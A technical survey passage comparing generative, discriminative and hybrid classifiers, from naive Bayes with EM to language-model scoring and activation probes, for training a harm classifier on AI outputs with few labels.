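In *Semi-Supervised Text Classification Using EM*, Nigam, McCallum and Mitchell examined why adding unlabeled documents made a classifier for the topic of company acquisitions less accurate when one cluster represented all other topics. Across their fitted models, the correlation between a model's probability and its accuracy was −0.99, so by increasing the probability, EM moved towards less accurate classifiers. With ten clusters for the other topics, the correlation was +0.55.

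The richer model gained 7.7 points over plain naive Bayes when Nigam and colleagues chose the number of clusters using the test set, and 0.3 points when they chose it by cross-validation on the 50 labels. Cross-validation usually picked too few clusters, which may be partly due to a shortcut they used to save computation and suspect favours smaller numbers of clusters. Even so, a developer should expect something closer to the smaller gain. Most of the 7.7 points came from the richer model rather than the unlabelled articles, since the model gained 5.1 points without them.

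### Setting the weight by formula

Fox-Roberts and Rosten (2014), in *Unbiased Generative Semi-Supervised Learning*, proposed a weight that needs no tuning. They split the joint log-likelihood into its two parts and average each over all the outputs that can inform it:

(1/m) Σ log p(y | x) over labelled outputs + 1/(m + u) Σ log p(x) over all outputs.

This sets c = 1 for any pool size. The fit converges to the same model as a joint fit to labels alone, but it estimates the second part from 500,500 outputs instead of 500. In the ordinary semi-supervised fit, by contrast, the model's divergence from the true distribution can be up to 1/λ times its lowest possible value, and 1/λ is about a thousand in the running example.

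The larger pool makes the estimated objective less noisy under a fairly weak condition. The condition fails only if the model has a strong enough tendency to predict labels best for the outputs it describes worst.

Fox-Roberts and Rosten compared the methods on nine small datasets, using a deliberately crude model with one Gaussian per class and no correlations. Averaging their error rates over the datasets gives 24.3% for labels alone, 31.8% for the ordinary semi-supervised fit and 24.6% for the corrected one. The correction removed almost all of the added error but didn't make the classifier more accurate than labels alone. The corrected fit did describe the data well, with the best joint likelihood of all the methods on five of the nine datasets.

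"Unbiased" here means only that the pool adds no bias. A joint model's own bias remains, so naive Bayes would still overcount repeated cues.

### Between the joint and the conditional fit

Reducing that bias requires c below 1. Guillaume Bouchard and Bill Triggs proposed in 2004 to maximise a weighted sum of the two log-likelihoods:

c log p(x, y) + (1 − c) log p(y | x) = log p(y | x) + c log p(x).

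This objective gives the joint fit at c = 1 and the discriminative fit at c = 0. The table shows the results for intermediate values of c in the earlier example of a cue listed five times, assuming unlimited labelled data.

| Weight c on describing the outputs | Estimated probability of harm when the cue is present |
|---|---|
| 1 (naive Bayes) | 71% |
| 0.9 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.2% |
| 0 (logistic regression) | 2.9% |

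Moving slightly away from the joint fit removes most of the bias. At c = 0.9 the classifier no longer flags every output with the cue. Variance rises, however, because a lower c makes the fit depend more on the few labels. *Bias-variance tradeoff in hybrid generative-discriminative models* (Bouchard, 2007) derives conditions under which some intermediate weight is guaranteed to generalise better.

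McCallum, Pal and colleagues, in *Multi-Conditional Learning*, used a close variant, α log p(y | x) + β log p(x | y). With β = 0 this is logistic regression, and with α = 0 it fits only the feature frequencies within each class. They think of the second term as a regulariser that pulls the weights towards values that also describe the text, whereas the usual penalty pulls every weight towards zero. Some reward models have a language-modelling loss that plays a similar part. Without any unlabelled data, the mixture was more accurate than both naive Bayes and logistic regression on 15 of 20 datasets (ten text collections, each with two vocabulary sizes). But the results were quite sensitive to α and β, which they could tune on half of each collection, usually far more than 500 labels.

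### Two sets of parameters

A weighted sum makes one set of parameters serve two purposes. Tom Minka's view of discriminative training, in which p(x) has its own copy θ′ of the parameters θ, suggests a different compromise. Lasserre, Bishop and Minka, in *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models*, let the two copies differ but penalise the distance between them. The objective is

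Σ log p(y | x, θ) over labelled outputs + Σ log p(x | θ′) over all outputs − ‖θ − θ′‖² / (2σ²),

plus any ordinary penalties on the parameters. As σ approaches zero, the copies must agree, and this becomes the ordinary semi-supervised joint fit. As σ grows without limit, the pool has no influence on θ, and the classifier is discriminative. In between, the pool shapes θ′, which pulls θ towards it. Bishop and Lasserre (2007), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, prefer this to a weighted sum because it is the likelihood of a well-defined model, although it doubles the number of parameters.

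Their synthetic example has two classes shaped like horizontal ellipses, each with two labelled points and 198 unlabelled ones. The model wrongly assumes that both classes are round. The joint fit put the boundary at right angles to the correct one, because two round clusters describe the pool best when they sit side by side. The discriminative fit used only the four labelled points. Intermediate values of σ gave the highest accuracy, both here and in a test on photographs of eight kinds of object, with 40 labelled images and 360 unlabelled ones. In a published comment, the statistician Herbert Lee pointed out that one could also use a larger family of models, closer to the truth.

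The choice of penalty also affects accuracy. Agarwal and Daumé (2009), in *Exponential Family Hybrid Semi-Supervised Learning*, replaced the squared distance with one suited to yes/no features, so that each discriminative weight influences the matching feature share as if it were a batch of extra observations. This raised average accuracy from 72.4% to 78.2% on three text collections with 10 or 25 labels per class. Agarwal and Daumé chose the three collections on which the squared distance had worked best in earlier experiments.

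### Counting most parameters and fitting a few

Another way to divide the work is to train some parameters generatively and others discriminatively. In Raina, Shen and colleagues (2003), in *Classification with Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Models*, each document has several regions, such as the header and body of a message. Naive Bayes estimates the word frequencies in each region by counting, and a discriminative fit decides how much each region should count. For an AI output and its prompt, the score could be

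s = b + w₁ · (sum of log ratios in the prompt) + w₂ · (sum of log ratios in the output).

Counting gives thousands of log ratios, so discriminative training on the 500 labels only has to fit b, w₁ and w₂. If one region repeats the same evidence five times, its weight can fall to one fifth. The method can't correct repetition that affects only some of the words in a region, because all the words in that region share one weight.

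Raina and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed to fit the discriminative part well grows only with the logarithm of the number of features and how often they occur. In their experiments, the hybrid could reach a lower error than either pure method. It is probably the easiest approach here to try with 500 labels because it needs no mixing weight. However, the log ratios look more reliable on the outputs used to estimate them than on new ones, so the developer should fit the region weights on outputs left out of the counts.

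### A comparison on six text collections

*Semi-Supervised Classification with Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Methods* (Druck, Pal and colleagues, 2007) compared the weighted sum and the coupled parameters with three standard methods, two of which also had semi-supervised versions. The comparison used six datasets, with two label counts for each, ranging from 5 to 25 per class, and up to 5,000 unlabelled examples. One of the standard methods was the support vector machine, which chooses the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Its semi-supervised version, the transductive support vector machine, also tries to keep the boundary away from unlabelled examples.

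| Method | Uses the pool | Mean accuracy over 12 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | No | 47.9% |
| Naive Bayes with EM | Yes | 43.9% |
| Support vector machine | No | 64.6% |
| Transductive support vector machine | Yes | 55.3% |
| Logistic regression | No | 60.9% |
| Weighted sum | Yes | 66.1% |
| Coupled parameters | Yes | 64.0% |

One of the hybrids was the most accurate method in nine of the 12 experiments and tied for first in another. The differences were sometimes large, which the averages don't show. On a task of marking names in text with 10 labels per class, EM reduced the accuracy of naive Bayes from 26.1% to 2.6%, while the weighted sum reached 88.6%. The two hybrids rarely did well on the same dataset. The weighted sum seemed to suit tasks with many classes or features, while the coupled parameters seemed to suit simpler tasks.

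Druck and colleagues acknowledge that these results are optimistic, because they chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the test set. They chose from 30 combinations of settings for the weighted sum and six for the ordinary support vector machine. An average lead of 1.5 points over a method that ignores the pool could easily disappear if a developer had to choose the settings with the training labels.

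A sensible weight is also hard to guess. For a 200-word text in which each word has a probability of about 1 in 1,000, log p(x) is about −1,400, while a coin-toss prediction of a two-class label contributes only −0.69. The log p(x) term can dominate even when its weight is small. In one of Druck and colleagues' runs, on blog posts with 40 labels, the hybrid reached 55.6% accuracy with c at roughly 0.001.

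### Choosing the weight with few labels

Suppose the developer sets aside 100 of the 500 labels to choose c, and a classifier gets 10 of them wrong. The standard error of the estimated error rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 16%. Most of the differences between the methods above are smaller than this uncertainty.

Testing two values of c on the same 100 outputs helps somewhat, because only the outputs where the resulting classifiers disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on 10, the 95% interval for the difference in error is still about ± 6 points. Detecting a true difference of 2 points even about half the time would take around 960 held-out labels. Cross-validation can use all 500 labels for testing, which narrows the interval to roughly ± 3 points.

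This is worse when harmful outputs are rare. If 6% of outputs are harmful, the 100 held-out outputs include about six harmful ones. If the classifier catches four of those six, the 95% confidence interval for the share of harmful outputs it catches runs from 22% to 96%.

Trying many weights and keeping the one with the lowest estimated error also tends to make that estimate too low. If ten settings all had a true error rate of 10% and their estimates were independent, the lowest estimate would average about 5%. Estimates from the same outputs are correlated, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

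There is also no reliable rule for which way to move the weight as the unlabelled pool grows. In Agarwal and Daumé's experiments, adding unlabelled messages from discussion groups about cars and aircraft moved the best setting towards the discriminative end. With film reviews, it moved towards the generative end, and the pool was harmful at some settings.

Druck and colleagues explain why the obvious alternatives also fail. Choosing the settings with the highest training likelihood led to overfitting. A separate validation set uses up labels that would almost certainly be more useful for training. Cross-validation trains on fewer labels than the final model will have, and the best weight depends on which labels the model trains on. Bishop and Lasserre suggest choosing σ by the marginal likelihood, which averages over all parameter values and needs no held-out labels, but hadn't yet tested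 this.

If the developer uses cross-validation to choose the weight, likelihood seems a better criterion than the error rate. When Fox-Roberts and Rosten tuned a weighted sum both ways, the average error was almost the same, at 26.0% using likelihood and 26.2% using the error rate. But choosing by error rate often gave very poor probabilities. On a diabetes dataset, for example, the average negative log-likelihood was 144 instead of 3.58. Both versions had a higher average error than a joint fit to the labels alone, which had no weight to tune and averaged 24.3%.

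## Language models used as joint models of text and label

The hybrid methods above limit the errors that a crude model of the text can cause. Another approach is to use a better model, and developers of language models already have one. A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens before it, so unlike naive Bayes, it doesn't have to treat features as independent.

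### Scoring the text under each label

To turn a language model into a generative classifier, a developer puts the label in front of each training text and trains the model as usual. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, do this by replacing the marker that normally opens a text with a special token for the class. The model then gives the probability of a text under a label as a sum over its tokens:

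log p(x | y) = Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y).

To classify a new output x, the developer scores it once per label y, with the label placed before the text, and picks the label with the highest log p(y) + log p(x | y). The table shows invented probabilities for a very short output.

| Token | Probability if harmful | Probability if acceptable | Difference in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
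| here | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| are | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| the | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| steps | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

The differences add up to 1.10, so the text is three times as likely under the harmful label. If 6% of outputs are harmful, the probability that this text is harmful is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.94), or 16%.

Classifying text with a joint language model resembles naive Bayes, except that each token's probability depends on the earlier tokens. When a phrase occurs five times, a good language model assigns high probability to the later copies under either label, so they add little to the difference between the labels' scores.

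The model must process each output once per label. With two labels and 500,000 outputs of 500 tokens each, it processes 500 million tokens, twice as many as a classifier that reads each output once. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative? Revisiting Text Classification in the Era of Transformers*, point out that the passes can run in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

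Putting the label last avoids the extra passes. The model learns log p(x) + log p(y | x), which is the same joint log-likelihood factored in the other order, and one pass gives the probability of each label. This classifier is discriminative at test time, and predicting the text is an additional training objective with weight c = 1 in the notation of the previous section. Unlabelled outputs are also easier to use, because the developer can train on the text and leave off the label. With the label first, the developer has to sum the probabilities over both labels, as in EM. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues call the label-last version pseudo-generative.

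### A small difference between two large numbers

Log-likelihoods are in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. A token with a probability of 37% contributes −1 nat, so a 500-token output of such tokens has a log-likelihood of −500 nats. Suppose an output scores −498 under the harmful label and −503 under the acceptable one. If 6% of outputs are harmful, the 5-nat difference gives a 90% probability of harm. The other 500 or so nats come from topic, grammar and wording, which are about equally likely under both labels. The 5 nats may come from a few tokens that name a substance or a quantity.

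Small errors can easily outweigh such a difference. Suppose that, because it was trained on only 30 harmful outputs, the model gives every token 2% less probability under the harmful label than it should. Over 500 tokens, this lowers the text's log-likelihood under that label by 10 nats, and the estimated probability of harm falls from 90% to 0.04%. Random errors partly cancel, but independent errors of 0.2 nats per token would still add up to about 4.5 nats, nearly as much as the difference between the labels.

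Training has the same problem, as it did with the weighted sums in the previous section. Predicting grammar and wording 1% better reduces the loss on this output by as much as the whole difference between the labels.

Even rounding errors can change the predicted labels. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) moved trained classifiers from a GPU at full precision to a CPU with 8-bit arithmetic. This changed about 0.3% of the labels from discriminative classifiers, about 2% from pseudo-generative (label-last) classifiers and 5.6% from label-first classifiers, with 39% changed for the worst label-first model. The discriminative classifiers had a different architecture, so the comparison between label-last and label-first models is more informative. They also show that a label-first score can drift further on longer texts, because it is a sum over tokens.

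Modelling the text can also make it easier for an attacker to tell whether a particular text was in the training data. *The Hidden Cost of Modeling p(x)* (2025) therefore urges caution with generative classifiers where privacy matters. This would apply if the labelled outputs came from users' conversations.

### When the developer owns the generator

AI outputs differ from most other text in one useful way: the developer can know exactly how likely each one was. The generator sampled the output one token at a time, and the product of the sampling probabilities is p(x). For a fixed prompt, Bayes' rule becomes

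p(harmful | x) = π p(x | harmful) / p(x),

where π is the harmful share of the outputs to that prompt.

The developer then doesn't need a separate model of acceptable outputs, because p(x) already covers them, and has to estimate only p(x | harmful) and π. The developer learns nothing more about p(x) from the 500,000 unlabelled outputs, because they are samples from that known distribution. The developer can also record p(x) during sampling, so classification takes one extra pass instead of two.

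To compute an output's probability exactly, the developer has to use the same model version, instructions and sampling settings that produced it. If the model reasons before it answers, the sampling probabilities give the joint probability of the reasoning and the answer. The probability of the answer alone is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, which is impractical to compute.

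The harmful share π is harder to estimate. It may be close to zero for a question about gardening and much higher for one about poisons. Predicting π from the prompt is itself a classification problem, and 500 labels spread over hundreds of prompts give little information about any one prompt.

An exact p(x) also doesn't make the estimate of p(x | harmful) any less delicate. Suppose log p(x) is −500 and π is 6%. Each probability of harm then corresponds to one value of log p(x | harmful):

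| Probability of harm | log p(x given harmful) |
|---|---|
| 1% | −501.8 |
| 6% | −500.0 |
| 50% | −497.9 |
| 90% | −497.3 |
| 100% | −497.2 |

If the true probability that a text is harmful is 50%, overestimating log p(x | harmful) by 1 nat, or 0.2%, gives an estimate of 136%, which is impossible. A classifier with a model for each label can't produce a probability above 100%, because it divides by the sum of its two terms. Errors common to both models also cancel in the division.

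One way to get similar cancellation is to train a copy of the generator on the harmful outputs. The copy starts with the same probabilities as the original, so only the changes affect the ratio. But on average over harmful outputs, the true log p(x | harmful) can't exceed log p(x) by more than log(1/π), or 2.8 nats. If training makes each token of the 30 harmful outputs 10% more likely, their log-likelihood rises by 48 nats, which would be a clear sign of overfitting.

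Knowing the distribution of a generator's outputs, p(x), doesn't show where the boundary between harmful and harmless text lies, because companies with different guidelines can share a generator. Knowing the share of outputs that are harmful, π, isn't enough either. If π is 6%, and 6% of outputs give medication doses while another 6% explain how to pick locks, either group could be the harmful one. Any rule g(x) for the probability of harm fits the same p(x) as long as its average is π, because setting p(x | harmful) = g(x) p(x) / π satisfies Bayes' rule. The developer therefore needs labels to choose between the rules.

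If the developer fixes p(x) at its known value, the log p(x) term in the joint training objective is constant, so the joint fit becomes a discriminative fit. To save labels, the developer still has to assume something about how harm appears in the text, for example that a small change to the generator's weights would be enough to make it write harmful outputs.

*Margin-calibrated Classifier Guidance for Property-driven Synthesis Planning* (2026) uses this form of Bayes' rule in the other direction. It multiplies the probabilities of a known generator of chemical reactions by those of a classifier to steer the generator towards reactions with a chosen property. The method still has to learn the classifier separately.

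An experiment by Li and colleagues also suggests that learning p(x) does little by itself. They trained the same network in three ways on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Training it to predict only the label gave 91.4% accuracy, and training it to predict the text and then the label gave 91.7%. Putting the label before the text lowered overall accuracy to 79.8%, but raised accuracy on the group of comments where each classifier did worst from 35.7% to 61.4%. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to less shortcut learning (reliance on cues that merely accompany the label in the training data), but Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, consider much of the evidence for that explanation indirect.

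### Networks trained from scratch

Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues (2017), in *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*, were the first to look for the two regimes in neural text classifiers. They used LSTMs, the standard networks for text before transformers. With 5 to 1,000 labels per class, the generative version almost always did better on five of the six datasets. With all the labels, the discriminative version did better on all six. On the Yahoo questions dataset, for example, its accuracy was 73.7%, compared with 70.5% for the better of two generative versions.

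They also tried a procedure that suits a developer with a lot of unlabelled text. They trained a language model on unlabelled text, froze it, and then used the labels only to fit a vector and a set of word biases for each class. On the five datasets tested, accuracy was at most two percentage points lower than that of a model trained on the labelled text in full, and sometimes slightly higher. But these runs used all the labels, so they don't show how well the procedure works with 500.

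Kasa, Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained five kinds of classifier:

- an *encoder*, which reads the whole text and predicts only the label;
- a language model with the label first;
- a language model with the label last;
- a *masked language model*, which learns to fill in tokens hidden at random and classifies by filling in a hidden label;
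- a *diffusion model*, which learns to restore texts with anything from a few to all of their tokens hidden, and classifies in the same way.

The 2,835 runs covered nine datasets, seven training-set sizes from 128 labels to the full data, three network sizes and three random seeds. The measure was F1, averaged over the classes in proportion to their size.

| Network | With few labels | With the full data |
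|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | All near chance | Encoder best |
| 6 layers | Diffusion best on every dataset | Encoder ahead of diffusion |
| 12 layers | Label-first and diffusion ahead of the encoder | Masked language model best on every dataset |

The two regimes therefore appeared only in the larger networks, possibly because a one-layer network has too little capacity to model the text and the label together. The 12-layer results also differ from Ng and Jordan's prediction, since the purely discriminative encoder didn't perform best even with ample data. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues suggest that training the network to fill in hidden words acts as a kind of pretraining and helps it find a better solution.

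With few labels, the label-last model generally did worse than the label-first model and varied more between runs, but with many labels it did better. This fits the idea that the label-last model is closer to a discriminative classifier. However, the diffusion model also predicts the label directly from the text and did well with few labels, so using Bayes' rule at test time can't be the only reason a model does well with few labels.

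One of the datasets is for a task close to safety classification. It contains about 23,000 training tweets, of which 5.8% are hate speech, 77.5% are offensive but not hateful, and the rest are neither. A random sample of 512 would include about 30 hateful tweets, which matches the number of harmful outputs in the running example. However, the averaged F1 is a poor measure of whether a classifier finds them, because a classifier that labelled every hateful tweet as offensive but not hateful, and made no other mistakes, would still score about 0.92.

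The noise tests used the full data. The table shows the percentage of tokens Kasa, Gupta and colleagues had to drop, or replace with random ones, before a 12-layer network's F1 fell by 10%.

| Classifier | Tokens dropped | Tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 51% | 32% |
| Label first | 38% | 29% |
| Label last | 47% | 22% |
| Masked language model | 34% | 31% |
| Diffusion | 54% | 36% |

The diffusion model was the most robust, probably because it trains on damaged text. The label-first model tolerated less noise than the encoder in both tests, so modelling the text doesn't by itself protect a classifier from corrupted inputs.

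The detailed calibration results are for film reviews with five grades of sentiment. The encoder was well calibrated at every training-set size, whereas the masked language model needed many labels to match it. The encoder may still have learned little from 128 labels, since a classifier that always predicts the base rates is also well calibrated. With few labels, the 12-layer label-first model was better calibrated than the label-last model on seven of the nine datasets. The diffusion model, as tested, gave only yes/no answers, which makes it hard to use for a developer who needs to choose a threshold.

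Short texts and unequal training budgets limit what the study implies for AI outputs. The average text had between 22 and 53 tokens in eight of the datasets and about 310 in the ninth, so errors accumulated over fewer tokens than they would in a 500-token output. The encoder trained for 30 passes over the data, the masked language model for 200 and the label-first model for up to 100.

The most important limitation is that every network started from random weights. An encoder trained on 128 tweets has to learn both English and the task from their labels alone. A generative model gets a training signal from every word, so it can learn much more about the language from the same tweets. A pretrained model has already learned the language, so this advantage could be much smaller for a developer who starts from one. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues started from random weights to separate the effect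 of the training method from that of the pretraining data, and they leave pretrained models to future work.

### Tuning the difference between the labels

A developer can also train a generative classifier first and then tune it to tell the labels apart. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference*, did this for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their model scores the second sentence given the first sentence and a label, much as a safety classifier could score an output given a prompt and a label. After 20 passes of ordinary generative training, they tuned it for 15 more with a discriminative loss. One option was the log loss,

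−log p(x | y) + log Σ p(x | y′), where the sum is over all labels y′.

When the labels are equally common, this is −log p(y | x). Anything that makes the text more likely under every label cancels out, so the tuning concentrates on the difference between the labels. In the example with scores of −498 and −503, the 500 nats they have in common cancel, and the loss is 0.007 if the output is harmful and 5.007 if it is acceptable.

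Using both stages worked better than using either alone. On SNLI, the largest dataset with this comparison, generative training alone reached 79.1%, discriminative training alone 80.1% and the combination 82.2%. Several other losses did better than the log loss. One of these leaves the correct label out of the sum, so with two labels it rewards a larger difference between them without limit. It had the highest accuracy on four of five datasets when trained on the full data. But it would probably push the probabilities towards 0 and 1, which is a disadvantage for a classifier with a threshold.

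Ding and colleagues also compared their model with discriminative classifiers that started from pretrained networks. The table shows the accuracy of their model and of one of these classifiers, RoBERTa, with 100 and 500 labels per class.

| Dataset | Generative, 100 | RoBERTa, 100 | Generative, 500 | RoBERTa, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 50.6% | 49.3% | 60.6% | 75.9% |
| MultiNLI | 49.0% | 42.7% | 60.6% | 68.8% |
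| SICK | 68.7% | 66.3% | 75.2% | 83.4% |
| RTE | 59.2% | 53.8% | 60.4% | 59.6% |
| MRPC | 66.2% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 80.3% |

The generative model did better than RoBERTa on four datasets with 100 labels per class, even though its word vectors were its only pretrained part. With 500 labels per class, RoBERTa did much better on four datasets. A developer with 250 harmful and 250 acceptable outputs would have a label count between these two.

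The generative model may have done better on SNLI because the labels in that dataset influenced the text. Writers received a sentence and a label, then wrote a second sentence to match. When Ding and colleagues instead scored the first sentence given the second, accuracy on SNLI dropped from 82.2% to 77.1%. Raters of AI outputs read the text first and then choose a label.

They also tested their generative model with wrong and unbalanced labels. Flipping 30% of the training labels lowered its accuracy on MRPC from 72.9% to 70.0%, while RoBERTa's fell from 87.1% to 76.8%. When they kept only 10% of one class in otherwise full training sets, RoBERTa did better than the generative model in six of seven cases.

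### Starting from a pretrained model

Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, compared both approaches using the same pretrained model, GPT-2 Large. They froze its weights and used *prompt tuning*, which fits the vectors of a few artificial tokens placed before the text. One version scored the text given the label and the other scored the label given the text, so the two are close to a generative-discriminative pair. A third method, *head tuning*, retrained only the final layer to predict the label. The table shows results with 16 labelled examples, averaged over 11 datasets.

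| Method | Mean accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning, text given label | 61.7% | 53.0% |
| Head tuning, label given text | 57.7% | 47.1% |
| Prompt tuning, label given text | 48.4% | 29.5% |

The generative version did better mainly because it was more stable. The discriminative version's best run was often better, but some of its runs did no better than guessing. In a further test on four datasets, head tuning beat the generative method with 64 labels, and both discriminative methods beat it with the full data. This is the two-regime pattern again, but head tuning overtook the generative method well before 500 labels.

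That point could shift if one class is rare. With 16 or 64 labels, having a rare class barely affected the generative version, while all the discriminative methods did worse. When the classes were close to evenly split, head tuning did as well as the generative version or better. The developer has 30 harmful outputs, about as many as each class had in an even split of 64 labels, so it isn't clear which method this result favours.

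Min and colleagues also assumed that all labels are equally common. Under that assumption, the short output in this section's first table would have a 75% probability of being harmful instead of 16%, so a safety classifier would have to use the actual rate of harmful outputs.

The results also depended on the task. Head tuning did much better than the generative version at identifying what kind of answer a question calls for (54.1% against 37.1%) and at telling subjective sentences from objective ones (86.3% against 75.5%). Min and colleagues think this is because these tasks have little in common with predicting text. The generative version did best on tasks such as sorting questions by topic, where the label makes many of the words more likely. Detecting harm might be more like the first two tasks, since a safe and an unsafe answer to the same question can share most of their words.

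Most comparisons from 2026 that use pretrained models address questions other than generative versus discriminative training. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) compared naive Bayes trained on labels with prompted language models of 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and no language model was more accurate than naive Bayes once labels were available. On the sentiment of financial news, a variant of naive Bayes reached 81.7% accuracy, while a 27-billion-parameter model reached 73.0% without examples and 70.6% with a few. This is good evidence that labels are valuable, but the study didn't tune the language models on them, so it doesn't separate the effects of generative and discriminative training.

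Pang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative classifiers: Rethinking MLLMs for Action Understanding*, tuned pretrained models to recognise actions in video. Their "generative" classifier writes out the name of the action, but it is discriminative in the older sense because it models only the label given the video. A model with a classification layer was faster and more accurate than this classifier, and it improved further when it was also trained to generate text.

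*Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (2026) uses Bayes' rule with a model of the input. It scores an image under each class and averages the scores over several token orders. This is possible because the image model can generate tokens in any order, but an ordinary language model processes text only from left to right.

None of these studies uses a few hundred labels to train the same large pretrained language model in three ways: with the label first, with the label last, and purely discriminatively. A developer could do this with the 500 labels they already have, and could start the label-first version from the generator itself.

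## Linear classifiers on the activations of a pretrained model

A developer can also use a pretrained model without changing it. For each token of an output, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes these activations as its features. To build one, the developer runs the model once over the 500 labelled outputs, stores one layer's activations at the last token of each, and fits a weighted sum of them to the labels.

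Pretraining provides much of the benefit that naive Bayes got from the unlabelled pool, without assuming that clusters in the text match the labels. The remaining task is to learn a linear rule on fixed features, which is the setting of the log n theorem. A probe on 4,096 activations has 4,097 parameters to fit from 500 labels.

### Naive Bayes on seven vision models

Zheng and colleagues tested the theorem in this setting. They froze seven pretrained vision models and trained naive Bayes and logistic regression on the models' features. They used CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. For each training-set size, they averaged the error over five random draws.

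Naive Bayes approached its own limiting error faster in all 14 settings, but the two-regime pattern, in which it also has lower error with few labels, appeared in only eight.

| Pretraining data | Models | Settings with two regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Images with class labels | ViT, ResNet | 4 of 4 |
| Images with captions | CLIP | 2 of 2 |
| Images alone | MoCov2, SimCLRv2, MAE, SimMIM | 2 of 8 |

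Zheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining with labels or captions produces features that vary more within each class and differ more between classes, and in their proof both properties speed up naive Bayes. Their measurements only partly support this suggestion. MAE and SimMIM had the highest minimum variance of the seven models but showed two regimes in only one of their four settings. ViT showed them in both of its settings, although its classes differed slightly less than those of MoCov2, which never showed two regimes.

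The proof doesn't guarantee the observed speed, either. It relies on an upper bound on the share of images whose scores are nearly tied. With 4,096 features, the measured values would put that bound at about 38 even for CLIP, the most favourable model, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 1.

It isn't obvious which group a language model belongs to. Like pretraining on images alone, predicting the next token needs no labels, but developers then train chat models on human-written answers and human preferences. The classes in CIFAR10 are also equally common, unlike harmful and acceptable outputs. Zheng and colleagues set the penalty for logistic regression to reproduce published results on the full training data, so it may not have suited the small samples.

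### The generative partner of a linear probe

Let δ be the average activation vector of harmful outputs minus that of acceptable ones, and let W be the within-class covariance, which measures how activations vary and correlate among outputs with the same label. Linear discriminant analysis has weights W⁻¹δ, and the usual generative probes differ only in the assumption made about W.

| Assumption about W | Weights | Name |
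|---|---|---|
| Equal variances, no correlations | δ | Mean difference |
| Unequal variances, no correlations | Each entry of δ divided by that activation's variance | Naive Bayes, or diagonal discriminant analysis |
| None | W⁻¹δ | Linear discriminant analysis |

Logistic regression is the discriminative partner in each case.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use the weights (W + tI)⁻¹δ, where I is the identity matrix, to move from discriminant analysis to the mean difference as t increases. The right t depends heavily on the model, so they set it as a multiple of the average variance per activation, which was about 0.01 in the Llama model they tested and between 4,000 and 7,000 in the Gemma model.

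The mean difference is popular partly because adding it to the activations can steer the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker cite studies, including one by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark first released in 2023, that found it can steer better than a trained probe. In Sadeghi and Becker's own tests, the directions that worked best for steering were at least as close to the mean difference as those that worked best for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A developer who only wants to detect harm has less reason to choose the mean difference.

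### Comparisons on language models

Most of these studies measure AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained probes to distinguish factual from hallucinated answers, using three models of about 7 billion parameters and three datasets. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model answered trivia questions correctly. They added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was accurate, so that features such as answer length wouldn't predict the label. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) used probes to predict the outcome when a model receives conflicting instructions.

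| Study | Training examples | Mean difference | Discriminant analysis | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, average | 3,300 to 16,000 | 0.834 | 0.920 | 0.952 |
| Bhandari and colleagues, Gemma | 643,000 | 0.657 | 0.767 | 0.728 |
| Bhandari and colleagues, Llama | 1.2 million | 0.552 | 0.656 | 0.625 |
| Bhandari and colleagues, Qwen | 1.2 million | 0.541 | 0.696 | 0.652 |
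| *How Language Models Choose Sides* | 5,000 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The last row gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes), and the other rows give AUROC. The scores from Bhandari and colleagues are validation scores, which they also used to choose the layer.

The mean difference performed worst every time, so correlations between activations matter. Bhandari and colleagues also tried the diagonal version of discriminant analysis, which is naive Bayes. Its AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.65 across layers and models, compared with 0.61 to 0.77 for the full version. The gap is the approximation error of the independence assumption, because with hundreds of thousands of examples there was little estimation error.

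The ranking of discriminant analysis and logistic regression is less consistent. Logistic regression did better in the study by Lee and colleagues, which used a strong penalty on large weights. It did worse in the study with over a million examples, although it should have done better there under the two-regime pattern. The fit with the lowest log-loss need not have the highest AUROC, just as it need not have the lowest error rate.

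Lee and colleagues also removed δ from the activations, and detection fell to 0.499. They take this as evidence that the signal is mostly a shift in the mean. But a linear probe would fail here whatever else the activations contain, because the logistic loss is lowest with every weight at zero when both classes have the same average. The rise from 0.834 to 0.920 when the probe also uses the covariance is more informative.

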